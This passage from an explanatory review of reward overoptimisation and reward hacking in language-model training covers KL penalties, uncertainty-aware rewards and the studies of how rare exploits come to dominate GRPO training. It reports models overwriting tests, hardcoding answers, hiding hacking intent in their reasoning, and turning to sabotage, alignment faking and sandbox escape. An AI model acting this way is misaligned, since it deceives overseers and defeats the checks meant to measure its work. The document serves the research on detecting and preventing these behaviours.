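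Random noise in the reward can't explain the decline. If the proxy equals the true reward plus independent noise, and both are normally distributed, selecting a response that scores x above average yields an expected true gain of

x × (variance of true reward) / (variance of true reward + variance of noise)

When the true reward and the error in the learned reward have equal variances, half of the apparent gain is real however hard one optimises, so the true reward never falls. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline they observed to extrapolation, as in the length example. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the decline, although reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation but did not overoptimise more.

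Later work found similar curves for direct alignment methods, which train the policy on the comparisons without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement learning formula also fits these methods, with GPT-4's preferences as the measure of quality. A simple quadratic in d fitted about equally well, so the evidence supports the rise and fall in quality more strongly than the exact formula.

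Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, propose one. They treat the true rewards of responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and prove that

gain in true reward ≤ σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)})

K is the KL divergence the policy is allowed, M is the number of comparisons, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The policy's gain is limited both by how far it can move from its starting point and by how much information the comparisons provide. With p = 1, increasing M from 600 to 300,000 raises the second limit by only 37%.

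They tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion, selecting among up to 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, a linear function of √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in the peak gold score, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. Log M did almost as well, at 99.0%, and √(log M) fit clearly better only for the larger proxies with noise-free labels.

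The practical advice is to let the KL budget grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons, so doubling the comparisons justifies raising it by at most about 0.7. The theory doesn't fix the constants, so developers can't use it to determine where to stop. Aouad and colleagues located each peak using the gold score, which developers don't have, and they selected or reweighted existing responses without training a policy.

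### Where the KL penalty fails

Developers commonly use a KL penalty to stop the policy before it reaches the declining part of the curve. In experiments by Gao and colleagues, the penalty worked like early stopping. When policies had moved the same distance from their starting point, those trained with the penalty had higher proxy scores but no measurably higher gold scores. They caution that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

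Distance from the reference model is also a coarse measure of harm. If a policy always gives a response to which the reference model assigns a probability of 0.001, its KL divergence on that prompt is 6.9. If it does this on one prompt in a hundred and matches the reference model on the rest, the average is only 0.07. A policy can therefore game the reward completely on a narrow class of prompts while staying within a small KL budget.

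*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail much more severely when the reward's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of an error falls more slowly than exponentially with its size. Suppose the reward model overrates a response from the reference policy by more than t with probability 1/t². A policy could behave like the reference policy 99.9% of the time and otherwise choose responses overrated by more than a million. Its average reward would rise by at least 1,000, while its KL divergence from the reference policy would be only about 0.02. If the errors are unrelated to quality, its responses would be no better on average.

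With normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, the same change would require a KL divergence of about 500 million, so the penalty would rule it out. Kwa and colleagues searched for extreme scores in existing reward models and found the scores consistent with light tails. But heavy tails are common in real-world quantities, so their result is mainly a warning about future rewards.

Some researchers replace the KL divergence with a measure that penalises large changes in probability more heavily. In *f-Divergence Regularized RLHF*, Wu, Shi and colleagues (2026) describe one such measure, the mixed chi-squared divergence, which adds a squared term to the KL divergence. They cite work by Huang and colleagues (2025) in which it reduced overoptimisation. Raising a response's probability from 0.001 to 1 gives a penalty of 6.9 under KL and about 1,006 under the mixed measure. Like the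 KL penalty, this measure holds back rare good answers as much as exploits.

### The same numbers, opposite choices

All of these penalties measure how far the policy has moved. Another approach asks how reliable the reward is for each response. Suppose a reward model also reports its uncertainty, and two answers to a prompt have these ratings:

| | Estimated reward | Uncertainty | Estimate plus uncertainty | Estimate minus uncertainty |
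|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.65 |
| Answer B | 0.75 | 0.30 | 1.05 | 0.45 |

Ignoring the uncertainty selects B, so ordinary reward maximisation already chooses the more uncertain option here. Adding the uncertainty, as an upper confidence bound does, also selects B. Subtracting it selects A, provided the developer subtracts more than a fifth of it.

Each choice suits a different purpose. If the uncertainties are standard deviations of independent normal distributions, B has a 57% chance of being the better answer, but it also has a 16% chance of being worse than 0.45, while A has almost no chance of that. A is therefore the safer choice for a user who will receive the answer.

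A developer deciding which answer to investigate would gain far more from investigating B. If the developer had to choose now and cared only about the average, they would pick B and expect a reward of 0.75. Learning B's exact value first would raise the expected reward to about 0.85, because the developer could switch to A if B turned out to be worse. Learning A's exact value first would add only 0.004 to the original 0.75.

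### Optimism in online preference learning

In online preference learning, developers repeatedly fit a reward model to the comparisons so far, train the policy on it, and have judges compare new responses from that policy. If exploration relies only on the policy's random sampling, the judges may never see an unusual but excellent response. *General Exploratory Bonus for Optimistic Exploration in RLHF* (Li, Oh and Li, 2025) cites a result by Xie and colleagues that the number of comparisons needed can grow exponentially as the weight β on the KL penalty shrinks.

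Estimating uncertainty directly takes a lot of compute for large models, so several methods build optimism into fitting the reward model. Among reward models that fit the comparisons about equally well, they favour the one under which the best achievable policy would score highest. They do this by adding a bonus to the fitting objective, equal to the maximum, over all policies, of expected reward minus the KL penalty.

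Li and colleagues prove that, in this form, the bonus has no effect on the policy. The earlier derivation of the best policy under a KL penalty expressed the reward as β log(π/π_ref) plus a constant, where π is the best policy for that reward. The bonus equals that constant, so raising it adds the same amount to every response's score, which changes neither the fit to the comparisons nor the policy. With some other penalties, the bonus does affect the policy, but it pushes the policy towards responses the reference model already gives often.

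Li and colleagues acknowledge that the practical versions of the earlier methods avoid this problem through approximations and adjustments. One adjustment is to measure rewards relative to the average for a fixed set of responses, which prevents shifts in that constant. If those responses come from the reference model, the bonus equals −β times the average of log(π/π_ref) over the reference model's responses, and it grows as the policy moves away from what the reference model usually writes.

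Their own method, the General Exploratory Bonus, adds a term that depends on the reference model's probabilities to offset the pull towards it. In a simple version, training lowers the probability of responses that came from the reference model and that the judges rejected, and the freed probability goes to other responses. They ran three rounds on two language models, with another reward model as the judge. These are win rates against the base model under a KL penalty:

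| Method | Mistral 7B (%) | Llama 3 8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| No bonus | 78.4 | 73.1 |
| Bonus in its original theoretical form | 78.4 | 73.1 |
| Three earlier practical methods | 77.6 to 79.7 | 71.6 to 74.2 |
| General Exploratory Bonus, three versions | 79.7 to 81.0 | 74.3 to 75.0 |

The second row matches the first exactly, as the proof predicts. The gains from the new bonus are small, and the variety of wording barely changed. The gains were larger when the model trained on 12,000 mathematics problems that the starting model had failed to solve in two attempts. After this training, the share of test problems solved at least once in 16 attempts rose from 56.9% to about 62%, averaged over three tests.

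This bonus uses a low probability under the reference model as a substitute for uncertainty, but the two can differ greatly. Gibberish has a low probability because it is bad, and a reward model may be confidently wrong about an ordinary-looking response. In the mathematics experiment, a verifier labeled the answers, which reliably corrected the method when an unusual response was wrong.

### Which comparisons reduce uncertainty

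A judge's comparison gives information only about the difference in value between two responses. *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Li and Yan, 2025) shows how an optimistic method can waste these comparisons. Suppose one response has a true reward of 1 and two others have 0. If the good response doesn't appear early, it remains uncertain how the two poor ones compare with it. Optimism then raises the probability of the poor ones, and judges keep comparing them with each other, which provides no information about the good response.

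VPO, an earlier method, provably has at least a 16% chance of staying far from the best policy for exp(r_max/β)/2 rounds, where r_max is the largest possible reward. If r_max is 20 times β, that is about 243 million rounds. Always comparing new responses with the reference model's can also fail. When the reference model nearly always answers badly, every decent response wins, and the judges never learn which of two decent responses is better.

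Li and Yan instead compare a response from the current policy with one from the previous policy. They prove that this method's total regret over T rounds grows no faster than about T^((β+1)/(β+2)), apart from other factors, which is roughly the square root of T when β is close to zero. The proof covers a single prompt with a finite list of A possible responses, and the bound includes a factor of A², which is enormous for free text.

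Wu and colleagues use the same pairing with an explicit uncertainty bonus and obtain regret that grows only with the logarithm of T. Their guarantee assumes a finite set of candidate reward functions that includes the true one, and calculating the bonus requires solving a difficult optimisation problem in every round. Both guarantees also assume that the judges' choices follow the Bradley-Terry model with the true reward. The model allows for random mistakes, which average out over many comparisons. But if judges consistently prefer a certain kind of bad answer, these algorithms learn to produce it, and producing it counts as low regret.

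### Ensembles and distributional rewards

Pessimistic methods also need an estimate of uncertainty. An ordinary reward model gives only a single score, so developers often train several models and measure how much their scores differ. They commonly combine the scores into one reward by taking the mean, taking the lowest score, or subtracting a multiple of the variance from the mean.

Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive all three rules from a single formula. They treat the reward of a response as a probability distribution and imagine an adversary who may shift it towards low values but pays for doing so. The resulting pessimistic reward is

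r_pess = −β log E[exp(−r/β)]

where E is the average over the distribution, and a small β makes the adversary strong. As β grows the formula approaches the mean, and as β approaches zero it approaches the lowest score. If the distribution is normal with mean μ and variance σ², it equals μ − σ²/(2β). Reversing both minus signs gives an optimistic reward, which in the normal case is μ + σ²/(2β). For answers A and B, the pessimistic version selects A only when β is below about 0.88, and the optimistic version always selects B.

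Disagreement in an ensemble is often far from normal. Suppose eight of ten reward models give a response 1 and the other two, which have noticed a flaw, give it 0:

| β | Mean | Exact pessimistic reward | Mean minus variance/(2β) | Lowest score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.80 | 0.16 | −0.09 | 0 |

With β = 0.1, the variance rule gives a reward below the lowest score in the ensemble. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the rule as a default for small ensembles, because the higher-order corrections are hard to estimate from a few scores. Even the variance estimate has a typical error of about 71% with five members. Their paper is purely theoretical, so it doesn't test whether the unified formula performs better than the rules it explains.

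In experiments by Coste and colleagues (2024) and Eisenstein and colleagues (2024), ensembles reduced reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that the members of an ensemble can share the same errors. If five reward models learn from the same data to reward padding, they all overrate a padded answer by a similar amount. The variance between their scores is then close to zero, so none of the three rules lowers the reward much.

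Pessimism also reduces how much a fixed set of comparisons must cover to support a performance guarantee. A method that takes its estimates at face value needs data on every policy it might choose, since one badly overrated response can lead to a bad choice. A pessimistic method can be guaranteed to do about as well as any policy that the data covers well. Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, prove a guarantee of this kind for finite lists of prompts and responses. They train several policies on separate parts of the data and give each response a probability based on the lowest that any of them assigns. They report improvements over standard direct preference optimisation on models of 7 to 34 billion parameters. Using separate data makes the policies' random errors more independent,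 but it doesn't remove a bias shared by all the comparisons.

### Turning curiosity into caution

Random network distillation, described in the previous section, pays an agent for observations on which a predictor network makes large errors. Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, reverse the sign and use the error as a penalty in best-of-N selection:

1. The target is the activity of an inner layer of the frozen reward model as it reads a prompt and response.
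2. A smaller predictor network learns to reproduce that activity on ordinary responses from the language model. No one has to label these responses.
3. For each new candidate, the method subtracts a multiple of the predictor's squared error from the reward.
4. It selects the candidate with the highest result.

They trained the predictor on responses to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and tested it on new GSM8K problems, on the harder MATH-500 and on BigBench-Hard, which is mostly not mathematical. The table gives the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512:

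| Selection by | GSM8K, best / 512 | MATH-500, best / 512 | BigBench-Hard, best / 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model | 79.3 / 71.5 | 11.5 / 8.5 | 17.3 / 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 / 80.3 | 13.6 / 11.9 | 22.9 / 22.1 |
| Both | 82.6 / 81.1 | 12.3 / 10.1 | 18.5 / 11.0 |

As the number of samples grew, selecting by reward alone lost 7.8 points on GSM8K, while the combination lost 1.5. On the other two tests, the reward model hurt more than it helped, and picking the most familiar-looking response worked better than any method that used the reward model's score. The combination still lost 7.5 points on BigBench-Hard, so pessimism did not make up for a reward that was wrong about most of the responses it rated.

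The best accuracy on GSM8K at N = 512 was 81.0% when the target was the reward model's own features, but 74.9% when it was a randomly initialised network, as in the original form of random network distillation. A more powerful predictor reproduced the features more accurately but made selection worse, because it was also accurate on unusual responses and so failed to flag them.

In one example from Yu and colleagues, the reward model's top-ranked answer out of a thousand candidates was long, wrong and ignored the required format. The penalty moved it to 996th. On another problem, the penalty raised a short, correct and properly formatted answer from 976th to first. Some of the improvement may therefore come from better formatting rather than better reasoning. The penalty would also lower the score of a correct solution in an unfamiliar style, and it would have little effect on a wrong answer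 that looked ordinary.

All of these results come from selecting among finished responses. In reinforcement learning, the policy would have many steps to find responses that earn both a high reward and a low penalty. If developers then retrained the predictor on the policy's new outputs, any exploit that had become common would become familiar to the predictor, and the penalty on it would shrink.

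### Optimistic labelling and pessimistic training

Optimism and pessimism can coexist if they govern different decisions. A developer could be optimistic when choosing what to send to the judges and pessimistic when choosing what to reinforce or deploy:

1. An exploratory policy proposes responses, and the developer picks those with a high estimate plus uncertainty.
2. Judges compare each one with a response whose quality is already well known.
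3. The developer refits the reward model and its uncertainty.
4. The policy meant for deployment trains on the estimate minus uncertainty.

The two policies have to be separate, because a policy trained to avoid uncertain responses would seldom produce any for the judges.

None of the experiments above tests this combination in full. An analysis by Gao and colleagues gives some support for collecting fresh labels, which the combination depends on. If developers divide training into k rounds and fit a new reward model for each, the reinforcement learning formula predicts an additional gold score of b·d·log k. This assumes that the constants stay the same from round to round and that the distances can be summed. The new labels correct extrapolation errors, since they cover the region the policy has just entered, but they don't reduce the loss from random noise.

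The scheme depends above all on judges who aren't fooled by the same outputs as the reward model. Suppose answer B is really worth 0.30, and that labelling reduces its uncertainty from 0.30 to 0.05:

| Labels on B | New estimate for B | B minus uncertainty | A minus uncertainty | Reinforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.45 | 0.65 | A |
| From accurate judges | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.65 | A |
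| From judges who are fooled and rate it 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.65 | B |

If the judges are fooled, labelling is worse than doing nothing. Pessimism had kept B out because its reward was uncertain, and the new labels remove that uncertainty but leave the error. Optimistic selection increases the danger because it keeps showing the judges unusual, highly rated responses until some fool them. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments leave this problem out, since the gold model is correct by definition. They mention a robotic hand trained on human feedback that learned only to appear to grasp a ball.

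The reported uncertainty also has to be accurate. If the reward model gave B an uncertainty of 0.02, its optimistic score would be 0.77 and its pessimistic score 0.73. B would get little priority for labelling and would still score higher than A in training. Hahami and colleagues suggest recording how confident the judges are, because the usual fitting method treats a 51% preference and a 99% preference as the same label.

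A developer can check whether responses are fooling the judges by having a second group, with more time or better tools, re-examine a random sample of the responses that training reinforced. If 5% of the reinforced responses had fooled the first group, a sample of 100 would contain at least one of them 99% of the time. The second group's verdicts should not be used in the reward, as with the independent check on Exploration-Distillation's filter.

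## How a rare exploit comes to dominate training

A reward computed by a program doesn't depend on fallible judges, but the program may have a loophole. In programming tasks, for example, a model may be able to rewrite the tests meant to check its code. Such an exploit can be very rare at the start of training and still become the model's usual behaviour within a few hundred steps.

### The arithmetic of a lone success

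Suppose a policy uses an exploit in 0.1% of its rollouts, and all its honest attempts at a hard problem fail. If one rollout in a group of G uses the exploit, GRPO gives that rollout an advantage of √(G − 1). The update then averages over the group, which divides the effect of each rollout by G:

| | Group of 16 | Group of 64 |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the group contains the exploit | 1.6% | 6.2% |
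| Advantage of a lone exploit | 3.87 | 7.94 |
| Advantage divided by group size | 0.24 | 0.12 |
| Chance multiplied by the divided advantage | 0.0038 | 0.0077 |

The larger group is almost four times as likely to contain the exploit, but a lone exploit in it has half the weight. On average, the larger group therefore pushes the model towards the exploit twice as strongly, but it takes four times as much computation.

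A training step covers many groups. With 16 prompts and 16 rollouts each, an exploit that occurs in 0.1% of rollouts appears in 23% of steps and has a 92% chance of appearing within ten steps. One that occurs in one rollout in a million has only a 5% chance of appearing in 200 steps. So an exploit can be too rare to appear in training, but a developer who reads a few hundred rollouts may still miss one that is likely to appear within ten steps.

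The push also grows as the exploit spreads, until half of the rollouts use it. If a fraction f of the group uses the exploit and the rest fail, an update raises the exploit's log-odds (the logarithm of the ratio of its probability to the probability of everything else) in proportion to √(f(1 − f)).

A simple model of training applies the average update at every step and gives the exploit the same probability on every prompt. With groups of 16, 88% of the steps needed to raise that probability from 0.1% to 50% occur while it is below 1%, and only 2% occur while it is above 10%. Groups of 64 reduce the total number of steps by almost half. A developer who watches only the average reward would see little change until shortly before the exploit takes over.

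Honest solutions slow the exploit's growth. If eight of the other fifteen rollouts solve the problem, the exploit's advantage is 0.88 instead of 3.87, and each honest rollout gets the same advantage. The exploit therefore gains most on problems the policy can't yet solve. It may also spread between problems more easily than honest solutions do, because the same few lines of code can disable the tests everywhere, while a correct program solves only one problem.

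### A planted exploit with a known starting rate

The AI company Prime Intellect measured the effect of the starting rate in *Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026). It trained a language model with one billion parameters to write stories about an ancient forest and added a hidden reward for one particular word. Each run rewarded a different word:

| Rewarded word | Share of stories with the word before training | Steps until half of stories contained it |
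|---|---|---|
| Tuesday | 0.16% | over 100 |
| Copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| Midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| Forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |

At step 100, "Tuesday" appeared in 47.7% of stories and was still becoming more common. Prime Intellect concludes that no exploit is too rare to become common, but the data support this only for exploits that appear during the run. If the reported batch size of 128 counts rollouts, "Tuesday" appeared in about one in five early steps, while a word the model used once in a million stories would appear in about 1% of hundred-step runs.

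In other runs, the model had to write prose that met formal requirements, such as using exactly five sentences and no commas. The hidden reward was for the word "silver", and the experimenters varied how they scored the visible requirements:

| Visible task | Visible score during training | Steps until half of responses contained "silver" |
|---|---|---|
| Meet every requirement at once | Stuck near 0 | 38 |
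| Meet only the easiest requirement | 1 from the start | 47 |
| Meet any one requirement | 1 from the start | 51 |
| Average over all requirements | Rose from 0.67 to 0.95 | 58 |
| Average over seven requirements | Rose from 0.72 to 0.90 | 77 |

The hidden word spread fastest when the visible score couldn't improve, either because the task was too hard or because the model already had full marks. Rollouts then differed mainly in the hidden reward, so GRPO had little else to reinforce. When the prompt forbade the letter v to block the word "silver", the visible task became harder and hacking increased for the same reason. Prime Intellect gives one figure per setting and no measure of variation, so the smaller differences in the table may be due to chance.

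### Predicting when hacking takes over

Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, tested whether developers can predict a takeover before they start a run. They trained two small models, Qwen3-0.6B and Qwen3-4B, on programming problems from the practice website LeetCode. Their 325 runs covered 33 recipes. A recipe is a combination of starting model, problem order and settings such as the learning rate and the number of rollouts per problem. Each run left one of two loopholes open:

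- **Overwriting.** The prompt says that a certain function will test the solution. If the model writes its own function with that name, passing it earns the full reward.
- **Memorising.** The prompt shows a few example tests. Code that only returns the expected answers to those examples earns the full reward.

Deng and colleagues define onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts hack. With the overwriting loophole, a rollout with a correct solution still counts as a hack if it also contains a test function that would undermine the check.

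The initial hacking rate did not determine when onset occurred. In one comparison, a policy that hacked more often before training took longer to reach onset than one that hacked less. This is compatible with Prime Intellect's results, which compare different words under the same model and task. All else being equal, a higher starting rate speeds up a takeover, but differences in the model or the recipe can outweigh this effect. Even repeated runs of one recipe reached onset at different times.

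More rollouts per problem led to earlier onset, as expected from the arithmetic above. The number of problems per step stayed the same, so these runs also used more computation per step. The common practice of starting with easy problems and moving to harder ones led to earlier onset than many other orders. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order concentrates hard problems late in training, when few correct solutions compete with the exploit.

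Their simulator, SimHack, tracks behaviour without training a language model:

1. For every problem, it stores the probabilities that a rollout is correct, a hack or neither. The starting values come from sampling the model before training.
2. It draws the outcomes of the next batch from these probabilities and weights them by their reward relative to the group, as GRPO does.
3. It updates the probabilities for all problems, because reinforcing a hack on one problem can make hacks more likely on others. The sizes of these effects come from fitting the simulator to real runs.
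4. It repeats steps 2 and 3 to the end of the run. A hundred such simulations give a distribution of onset times for the recipe.

Deng and colleagues fitted the simulator to ten runs of the smaller model and tested it on eight recipes for the larger one. Each of these recipes had ten real runs. They predicted the median onset of five of those runs, once with SimHack and once from the other five, and repeated this for many random splits:

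| Prediction from | Average error in median onset | Rank correlation across recipes |
|---|---|---|
| Five real runs of the same recipe | 23.5% | 0.67 |
| SimHack | 11.3% | 0.85 |

A rank correlation of 1 would mean that the method put all the recipes in the right order. Predictions from five real runs are poor because onset varies so much between runs. For one of the eight recipes, both methods have an error of exactly zero, probably because its runs never reached onset and the researchers recorded the last step as the onset. Without that recipe, SimHack's average error is 12.9%. The ten small runs took about 133 GPU-hours in total, and one run of the larger model took about 49, so the simulator saves computation when developers want to compare more than a few recipes.

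The researchers also used SimHack to choose four problem orders designed to delay hacking, then trained real models with them. On average, the onset of hacking came 96.6% later than with four baseline orders. Before onset, the rate of correct solutions without hacking was 4.7% higher in relative terms. The average may overstate the gain over a random order, because the baselines include one that begins with the easiest problems and one that begins with the problems most prone to hacking. Delaying hacking does not close the loophole, so developers still have to notice the hacking and stop the run.

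These results cover two known loopholes that a program can detect, and models with at most four billion parameters. Of the 325 runs, 305 used the overwriting loophole, including those for the eight test recipes. The simulator also needs earlier runs in the same environment with the hacks already labelled, so it can't predict an exploit that no one has identified.

### Exploits learned by imitation

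Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) found in *Countdown-Code* that imitating worked solutions before reinforcement learning can prepare a model to hack. In their task, an arithmetic game, the model must combine given numbers to reach a target. The model can edit both the file that states the problem and the file that checks the answer, so it can also pass by changing the problem or disabling the check. The researchers compare its answer with the original numbers to tell whether it really solved the problem.

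Six of eight models trained directly with reinforcement learning never learned to hack and improved at the game instead. The researchers then had the resistant models imitate about 15,600 solutions from o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model, before reinforcement learning. They had kept every solution that passed the tests, as developers commonly do, and about 1.2% of these had passed by cheating. The models still almost never hacked after the imitation stage, but hacking rose sharply in several of them within 100 steps of reinforcement learning. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct eventually hacked on 96% of problems when it always chose the most likely token.

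Llama-3.1-8B still didn't learn to hack, and the hacking rates of two smaller models stayed below 20%. One of these, Llama-3.2-3B, had imitated roughly 190 cheating solutions among the 15,600 (about 1.2%). In a later test, it imitated only 100 among 2,000 (5%), and its hacking rate rose to about 80%. The share of cheating examples therefore seems to matter more than their number. With the size of the data set fixed, a larger share also made hacking start earlier.

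*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Machine Intelligence Research Institute, 2026) recounts a similar process in OpenAI's explanation for a harmless quirk of ChatGPT, its tendency to mention creatures such as goblins. A reward model that OpenAI had built to encourage a "nerdy" personality happened to score outputs higher if they mentioned such creatures. Training made these mentions more common, and OpenAI then fine-tuned new models on some of the outputs.

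*Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) adds three environments in which Qwen3-4B learns to hack. One involves overwriting tests, as in SimHack, and another rewards a medical chatbot for telling users what they want to hear (sycophancy). The controlled studies all show that reinforcement learning can turn a very rare exploit into common behaviour. Those by Prime Intellect, Khalifa and colleagues, and Deng and colleagues also link hacking to a lack of progress on the intended task. In Countdown-Code, some models began using the exploit when their true reward stopped rising, although others used it in place of correct solutions they could already produce.

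The studies differ on how reliably an exploit takes over. The six resistant models in Countdown-Code are evidence that a loophole alone is not enough. They may have sampled the exploit too rarely for training to reinforce it. Imitation may then have raised its probability enough for training to reinforce it.

### Effects outside the training task

A model that has learned to exploit one environment may also misbehave in others. Khalifa and colleagues trained three models on Countdown-Code and then tested them on HumanEval, a set of ordinary programming tasks. For Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the share of hacks among solutions that passed the visible tests rose from 4% before any training to 41% afterward. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, it rose from 3% to 38%. The models used a different exploit on HumanEval, writing the answers to the visible tests directly into the code. Another language model identified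 the hacks, and its labels agreed moderately to substantially with those of human reviewers.

MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, found that reward hacking can lead to much broader misbehavior. They told a pretrained model about possible exploits, through either prompts or synthetic training documents, and then trained it in programming environments that Anthropic uses for its own models. The model learned to use the exploits, and also began to cooperate with malicious users, reason about harmful goals and fake agreement with its training objectives. When the researchers used it as a programming assistant, it attempted sabotage, including in the study's own code.

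In August 2026, Anthropic trained another model in programming environments with known loopholes. According to the news magazine Exame (2026), the model learned to exploit them and, in simulated cybersecurity tests, escaped from an isolated environment and tried to obtain credentials. Exame notes that the researchers designed the study to investigate such behaviour under controlled conditions.

Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute also studied the effect outside a company's production training, in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. They released their code and some of their models, which makes independent checks easier. Both Anthropic studies used environments with loopholes the researchers already knew about, and MacDiarmid and colleagues also told the model about the exploits. These two studies show that reinforced hacking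 can lead to wider misconduct, but they don't measure how often it does so in ordinary training.

One possible explanation is that training reinforces something more general than a particular trick. OpenAI calls a model reward-seeking if it represents its grader and adapts its behaviour to what it believes the grader rewards. It reports that training checkpoints of several frontier models reason explicitly about what the grader will reward. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, propose that a model trained on a proxy reward learns a related skill before any hacking becomes visible, that of judging whether an answer is correct and predicting whether the proxy will accept it. Such a skill would carry over to new tasks more easily than a single exploit.

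Hacking can also spread to models that never trained in the flawed environment. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, trained four open models that had learned about exploits from synthetic documents. They then gave other models programs from two of the trained models as reference material for new problems. Given ten programs from one of these models, Claude Opus 4.7 hacked in 85% of its submissions, while GPT-5.5 did so in 0.4%. Programs from models trained only on the documents, or only with reinforcement learning, had almost no effect.

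### Repairing environments and data

The most direct remedy is to close the loophole so that the exploit no longer earns a reward, but this is hard to do for every environment. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic discusses incidents in which its models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. Deng and colleagues cite the same post as reporting that exploits and loopholes had begun to outpace efforts to filter or fix them. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have pointed to their reinforcement learning environments as a source of such problems. In a later assessment, Anthropic describes renewed work to fix or remove environments that encourage misconduct, but warns that reducing reward hacking gets harder as models advance.

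Khalifa and colleagues compared several remedies on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model that hacked on 96% of problems after imitating the contaminated data:

| Remedy | Hacking | Success at the real task |
|---|---|---|
| Remove cheating examples before imitation | Near zero throughout | About 78%, the highest |
| Penalise detected hacks | Below 20% | Recovered and kept improving |
| Mild prompt against changing the tests | Below 20% | About 40% |
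| Strict prompt against changing the tests | Below 20% | Fell to zero |
| Prompt that asks for the exploit, removed after training | Near zero without the prompt | Fell early, then partly recovered |

Cleaning the imitation data worked best, and developers need to do it only once. It requires an accurate check of every example, which was easy in an arithmetic game but may take a lot of work for large software projects. It also can't remove an exploit that the policy discovers by itself during reinforcement learning, which happened with two of the eight models.

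*Right in the Right Way* (2026) uses *Countdown-Code* to test a remedy that combines the flawed test reward with a second reward, which a network learns from demonstrations. The method was nearly as accurate as training on the true reward and led to very little hacking, even though 10% of the demonstrations contained hacks. According to the paper, the method depends on demonstrations of the desired behaviour and won't always prevent hacking.

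### Penalising detected hacks

A penalty needs a detector that runs throughout training, but the detector doesn't need the right answer. In Countdown-Code, every hack requires a change to one of the files, so comparing them with the originals is enough to detect it. Khalifa and colleagues tested penalties that reduced the reward for a hack from 1 to 0.75, 0.50 or 0.25, and the larger ones worked better. With larger penalties, the hacking rate on HumanEval also fell from 38% to 15%.

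A partial penalty for hacking can fail under GRPO because dividing by the standard deviation can cancel it. If a group contains one hack with a reward of 0.25 and fifteen failures with a reward of 0, the hack gets an advantage of +3.87, the same as it would without a penalty. If eight of those failures are replaced by honest solutions with a reward of 1, the hack's advantage falls to −0.54. A partial penalty therefore works only where honest solutions are common enough, which makes it least reliable on hard problems. Giving hacks a lower reward than honest failures avoids this problem.

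Penalties can also make hacking harder to see. In work by Baker and colleagues (2025), summarised by Khalifa and colleagues, increased optimisation pressure led a model to hide its intent in its written reasoning while it continued to hack. Concealment can also arise without a penalty. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues used another language model to check whether their trained models' reasoning disclosed the hacks in their code. The reasoning hid the hacks or presented them as legitimate in about 30% of cases for the two Qwen models and in nearly all cases for the Llama and Gemma models. Detectors that examine the code or the files are therefore safer than those that rely on the model's explanations.

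### Prompts that permit the exploit

Another remedy is inoculation prompting, in which developers tell the model during training that the exploit is acceptable, then remove that prompt before deployment. According to a Particle News summary of the study by MacDiarmid and colleagues, such prompts reduced the wider misconduct by roughly 75–90%, though the model still hacked in more than 99% of cases. A plausible explanation is that when the prompt permits the exploit, training reinforces following the prompt rather than breaking the rules.

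Such prompts limit what else the model learns from hacking, but don't stop the hacking during training. If the policy spends most of its rollouts on the exploit, it gets less practice at the real task, which fits the early fall in Countdown-Code. Developers must also either know about the exploit in advance or write a prompt general enough to cover unknown ones.

The obvious alternative is to forbid the exploit, but the evidence for that is worse. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues found that prohibitions delayed and reduced hacking without preventing it. In Prime Intellect's experiment with the word "silver", a prompt that forbade writing about metals actually sped up the takeover:

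| Prompt | Takeover step, 1B model | Takeover step, 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| No added instruction | 64 | 66 |
| Don't write about metals | 41 | 53 |
| You may optimise for any scoring pattern | 51 | None within 100 steps |

Prime Intellect suggests that mentioning metals in the prompt made related words more likely, even though the prompt said "don't". This may be a weakness of small models. The effect also depends on the exploit being a word, so it is little evidence of what happens when a prompt forbids changing tests.

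The forum post *A quick list of reward hacking interventions* proposes using different prompts for sampling and for the update. The sampling prompt includes a request not to hack, but the update treats the resulting rollouts as answers to a prompt without that request. If the request works, fewer rollouts contain the exploit, and training reinforces honest solutions even when the prompt doesn't ask for them. According to the simple model above, cutting a rare exploit's sampling rate to a tenth should make it take about ten times as long to dominate training. The post also suggests reducing exploration in general, but this would hold back rare good solutions too, as a strong KL penalty would.

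## Settling on unsafe behaviour that pays locally

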